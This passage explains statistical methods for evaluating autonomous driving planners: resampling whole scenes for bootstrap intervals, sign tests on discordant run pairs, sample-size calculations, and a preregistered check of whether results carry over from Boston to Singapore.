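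Other repeated measurements create the same dependence. Panda and colleagues made 3,062 removals in 210 images. The 4,428 planner-scene combinations in the check-up come from 246 scenes, six planners and three input speeds. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of language models, applies several edits to each text example and warns that treating the edits as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

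### Resampling whole scenes

The bootstrap is a way to calculate a confidence interval by resampling the data. To allow for dependence within scenes, a researcher resamples scenes instead of frames:

1. Draw as many scenes as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some scenes appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every frame, edit, seed and speed that belongs to each drawn scene.
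3. Recalculate the average effect, or whatever other statistic the study reports.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

The procedure also works for medians, ratios of means and rank correlations, which have no simple formula for their error. To compare two planners, the researcher calculates both results on the same resampled scenes and finds the interval for the difference. Using the same scenes usually makes the interval narrower, because a scene that is hard for one planner is often hard for the other.

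Several recent driving studies resample whole scenes. *PlanContext* (2026) compares 23 models on 5,911 scenes under several conditions and draws 10,000 resamples, always keeping the conditions of a scene together. For the models ranked second to seventh, the interval for the difference between each neighbouring pair includes zero. Three models score zero in every resample, so their intervals have no width. Their true scores could still be above zero, because resampling can't produce a success that never occurred in the data.

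*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) tests whether planning risk can be predicted from statistics on how strongly parts of the input influence a plan, and it resamples by scene to estimate uncertainty. One statistic had a correlation with plan error of 0.285 ± 0.046 for the planner BridgeAD but 0.035 ± 0.041 for GenAD, so only the first is clearly different from zero. With only 100 resamples, the ends of the intervals are imprecise. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) resamples whole scenarios for a planner that outputs which driving rules shaped its plan. These studies measure attribution rather than the effects of scene edits, but those effects need to be resampled by scene too.

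A benchmark may cut several scenes from one recorded drive, with the same weather, streets and cameras, so a scene is sometimes still too small a unit for the analysis. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate intervals by both scene and driving log, and adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. The 0.029 gain in NAVSIM's original score from upgrading DiffusionDrive to DiffusionDriveV2 met their criteria, but a 0.003 rise in the extended score did not.

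The number of independent recordings can be very small. NeuroNCAP, the crash benchmark, has 14, and *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* resamples whole recordings, keeping each one's runs and crash types together. Running each scenario 100 times gives a precise result for those 14 streets but little information about others. Bootstrap intervals from so few recordings tend to be too narrow.

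### Collisions averted and collisions caused

Comparing the collision rates with the object visible and with it hidden doesn't show how many individual scenes had a different outcome. If both rates are 10%, the planner may have collided in the same scenes both times, or in completely different ones.

You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, found that success rates that score each run separately can hide the fact that a model ignores instructions entirely. They ran driving models twice from the same starting scene and changed only the passenger's instruction, for instance from "turn left" to "go straight". A model that always turns left succeeds in half of these runs but never in both runs of a pair. In their main CARLA tests, 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful counterpart.

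Each pair of runs has four possible collision outcomes. If the vehicle collides in both runs or in neither, the pair gives no evidence about the direction of the effect. The test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which seeing the pedestrian either averted a collision or caused one. If seeing the pedestrian made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way.

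In the check-up, seeing the pedestrian averted nine collisions for DiffusionDrive and caused five. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 in 14 fair coin tosses is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\frac{1}{2^{14}} = \frac{2\times 3{,}473}{16{,}384} \approx 0.42$$

Chance would therefore produce such a split in about two of every five studies. For SimLingo, seeing the pedestrian averted 21 collisions and caused 30, which gives a $p$-value of about 0.26.

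The other four planners had at most five discordant pairs in either direction. Even a split of 5 to 0 gives a $p$ of 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% level for any of them. DiffusionDriveV2 is one of the four, and its halved collision rate, which looked like the clearest useful response in the check-up, comes from only a few frames. There are too few discordant pairs to conclude that the pedestrian has no effect on these planners' collisions.

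The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares a fixed vision-language-action model with and without an intervention, using three pairs per scene. The paper warns that treating these repeats as independent can make the test's $p$-values too small, so it relies instead on intervals from resampling whole scenes 20,000 times. If Yang and colleagues counted the same frame at several input speeds, their test has the same weakness.

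The number of pairs needed depends on how often the edit changes the outcome. Let $p_c$ be the share of pairs in which the edit causes a collision and $p_a$ the share in which it averts one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the study needs about

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{p_c+p_a}+0.84\sqrt{p_c+p_a-(p_c-p_a)^2}\Big)^2}{(p_c-p_a)^2}$$

pairs. If an edit causes collisions in 3% of pairs and averts them in 1%, this comes to about 780 pairs. Only about 31 of them would be discordant, roughly 23 in one direction and 8 in the other. The exact test is slightly stricter than the approximation behind the formula, so it needs somewhat more.

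The 780 pairs are enough only if they are independent. With five pairs from each scene and a within-scene correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the study needs about 1,100 pairs from 220 scenes. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had 236 nuScenes frames with a pedestrian nearby.

Matching greatly reduces the number of scenes needed only if the two runs in a pair usually agree. Suppose the vehicle collides in 20% of the original scenes and 22% of the edited ones. Detecting that difference with separate sets of scenes would take about 6,500 scenes per version. With matched runs, it takes about 780 pairs if only 4% of pairs disagree. But if random draws decide most collisions, so that a third of the pairs disagree, it takes about 6,500 pairs. Averaging several seeds per scene helps in that case.

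### How many frames the check-up needs

To estimate how many frames are needed to reach a conclusion, Yang and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from the 170 nuScenes frames that all six planners shared. They drew 400 subsets of each size and measured how much each result varied among them.

| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Darkening moves the plan further than removing the pedestrian | At most 14 for every planner |
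| Planned distance differs from the human's | At most 51 for four planners |
| Same, for AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Order of the planners by exposure | 10 |
| Order of the planners by specificity | 40 |
| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326 |

The number of frames needed depends mostly on how far a result lies from the threshold. Halving that distance requires four times as many frames. The lighting result needs few frames because every planner's ratio is well below 1, while AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 need many for exposure because they plan almost the same distance as the human. The two orderings count as settled when nearly all the subsets have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with the full set, which still allows some planners to change places.

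Hazard sensitivity needs the most frames because it uses only those in which the planner has to react. For four planners, the estimate is extrapolated beyond the 170 available frames, using a curve that fit the data poorly. SimLingo's hazard sensitivity is almost exactly zero, so no practical number of frames would show that it differs from zero. Choosing only frames in which the blind plan is unsafe would reduce the total, since the others don't contribute to this measure.

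These counts are probably too low for someone collecting data at a new site. The random subsets drew frames from the whole pool, so a subset of 14 could come from many drives. Yang and colleagues say a few dozen frames amount to 3 to 13 recorded scenes. With a within-scene correlation of 0.5, 40 frames from three scenes would give only about as much information as six independent frames.

### From Boston to Singapore

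An interval from one city doesn't show how much the effect would change in another. To test how effects change between cities, Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames, with rules for judging them, before calculating any results for 148 Singapore frames. Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. They judged the predictions on five planners because they had replaced the sixth, Alpamayo-R1, with Alpamayo-1.5 after writing the predictions.

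| Prediction | Held? | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening moves every plan further than removing the pedestrian | Yes | Upper limit of the ratio at most 0.70 |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15, including its upper limit | No | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two planners |
| Exposure order carries over, with SimLingo highest and DiffusionDrive lowest | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
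| Specificity order carries over, with SimLingo lowest | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60 |
| More than 70% of 15 values stay inside their Boston intervals | No | 60% |
| Planners whose plans shift in more different directions after the two edits change less between cities | No | Correlation −0.90, the opposite |
| SimLingo collides most, with or without the pedestrian, and the two rates differ by under 3 points | Yes | Difference of 2.7 points |

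Four of the seven held, but the strength of the evidence for them varies. With five planners, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent planners. The specificity order barely met the required 0.60, and a random order that satisfied the same condition on SimLingo would have reached 0.60 about 9% of the time.

The failed prediction about hazard sensitivity mainly reflects imprecise estimates. The two estimates were 0.09 and 0.11, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above 0.15.

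The values themselves shifted more than expected from sampling error. If the effects were the same in both cities, about 88% of the Singapore values should have been inside the Boston intervals, given the two sample sizes, but only nine of 15 were. Some of the misses may have occurred because the Boston intervals were too narrow, which would happen if they were calculated as though frames from the same drive were independent. Otherwise, the planners' responses do differ between the cities, and a value measured in one shouldn't be used as an estimate for the other. Both sets of frames come from nuScenes and the same type of sensors, so the test doesn't show whether the orderings would stay the same with a different camera or vehicle.
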